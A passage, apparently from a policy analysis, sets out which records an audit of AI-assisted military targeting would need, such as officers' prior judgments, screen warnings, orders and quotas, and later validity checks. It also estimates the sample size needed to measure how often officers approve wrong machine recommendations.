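| On a random sample of cases, the officer's judgment before seeing the recommendation | Whether the advice changed the decision |
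| The age and source of the data, and any warnings on the screen | Whether the officer could have spotted the error, and which prompts officers ignored |
| The time spent on each case and the evidence the officer opened | Whether approval followed a real check |
| The orders in force, including any quota and who had the power to refuse | Whether approval reflected trust or obedience |
| Whether AI contributed to any document in the file | Whether the officer knew that there was machine advice to question |
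| A later judgment on whether the target was valid, for approved and rejected targets alike | Which decisions were right |

The last of these is the hardest to get. After a strike, investigators can sometimes examine the site, but nobody inspects a building that an officer decided to spare. Auditors could instead use later intelligence to re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected nominations, without knowing what the officer had decided. Withholding the decision would limit hindsight bias, though the auditors would still sometimes be wrong. They would also need sources outside the targeting database, or they would confirm its mistakes.

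Such an audit would need roughly 100 wrong recommendations to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share that officers approve. If 2 per cent of nominations were wrong, auditors would have to examine about 5,000 to find that many. The war has produced enough decisions for an audit of this size. The American military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
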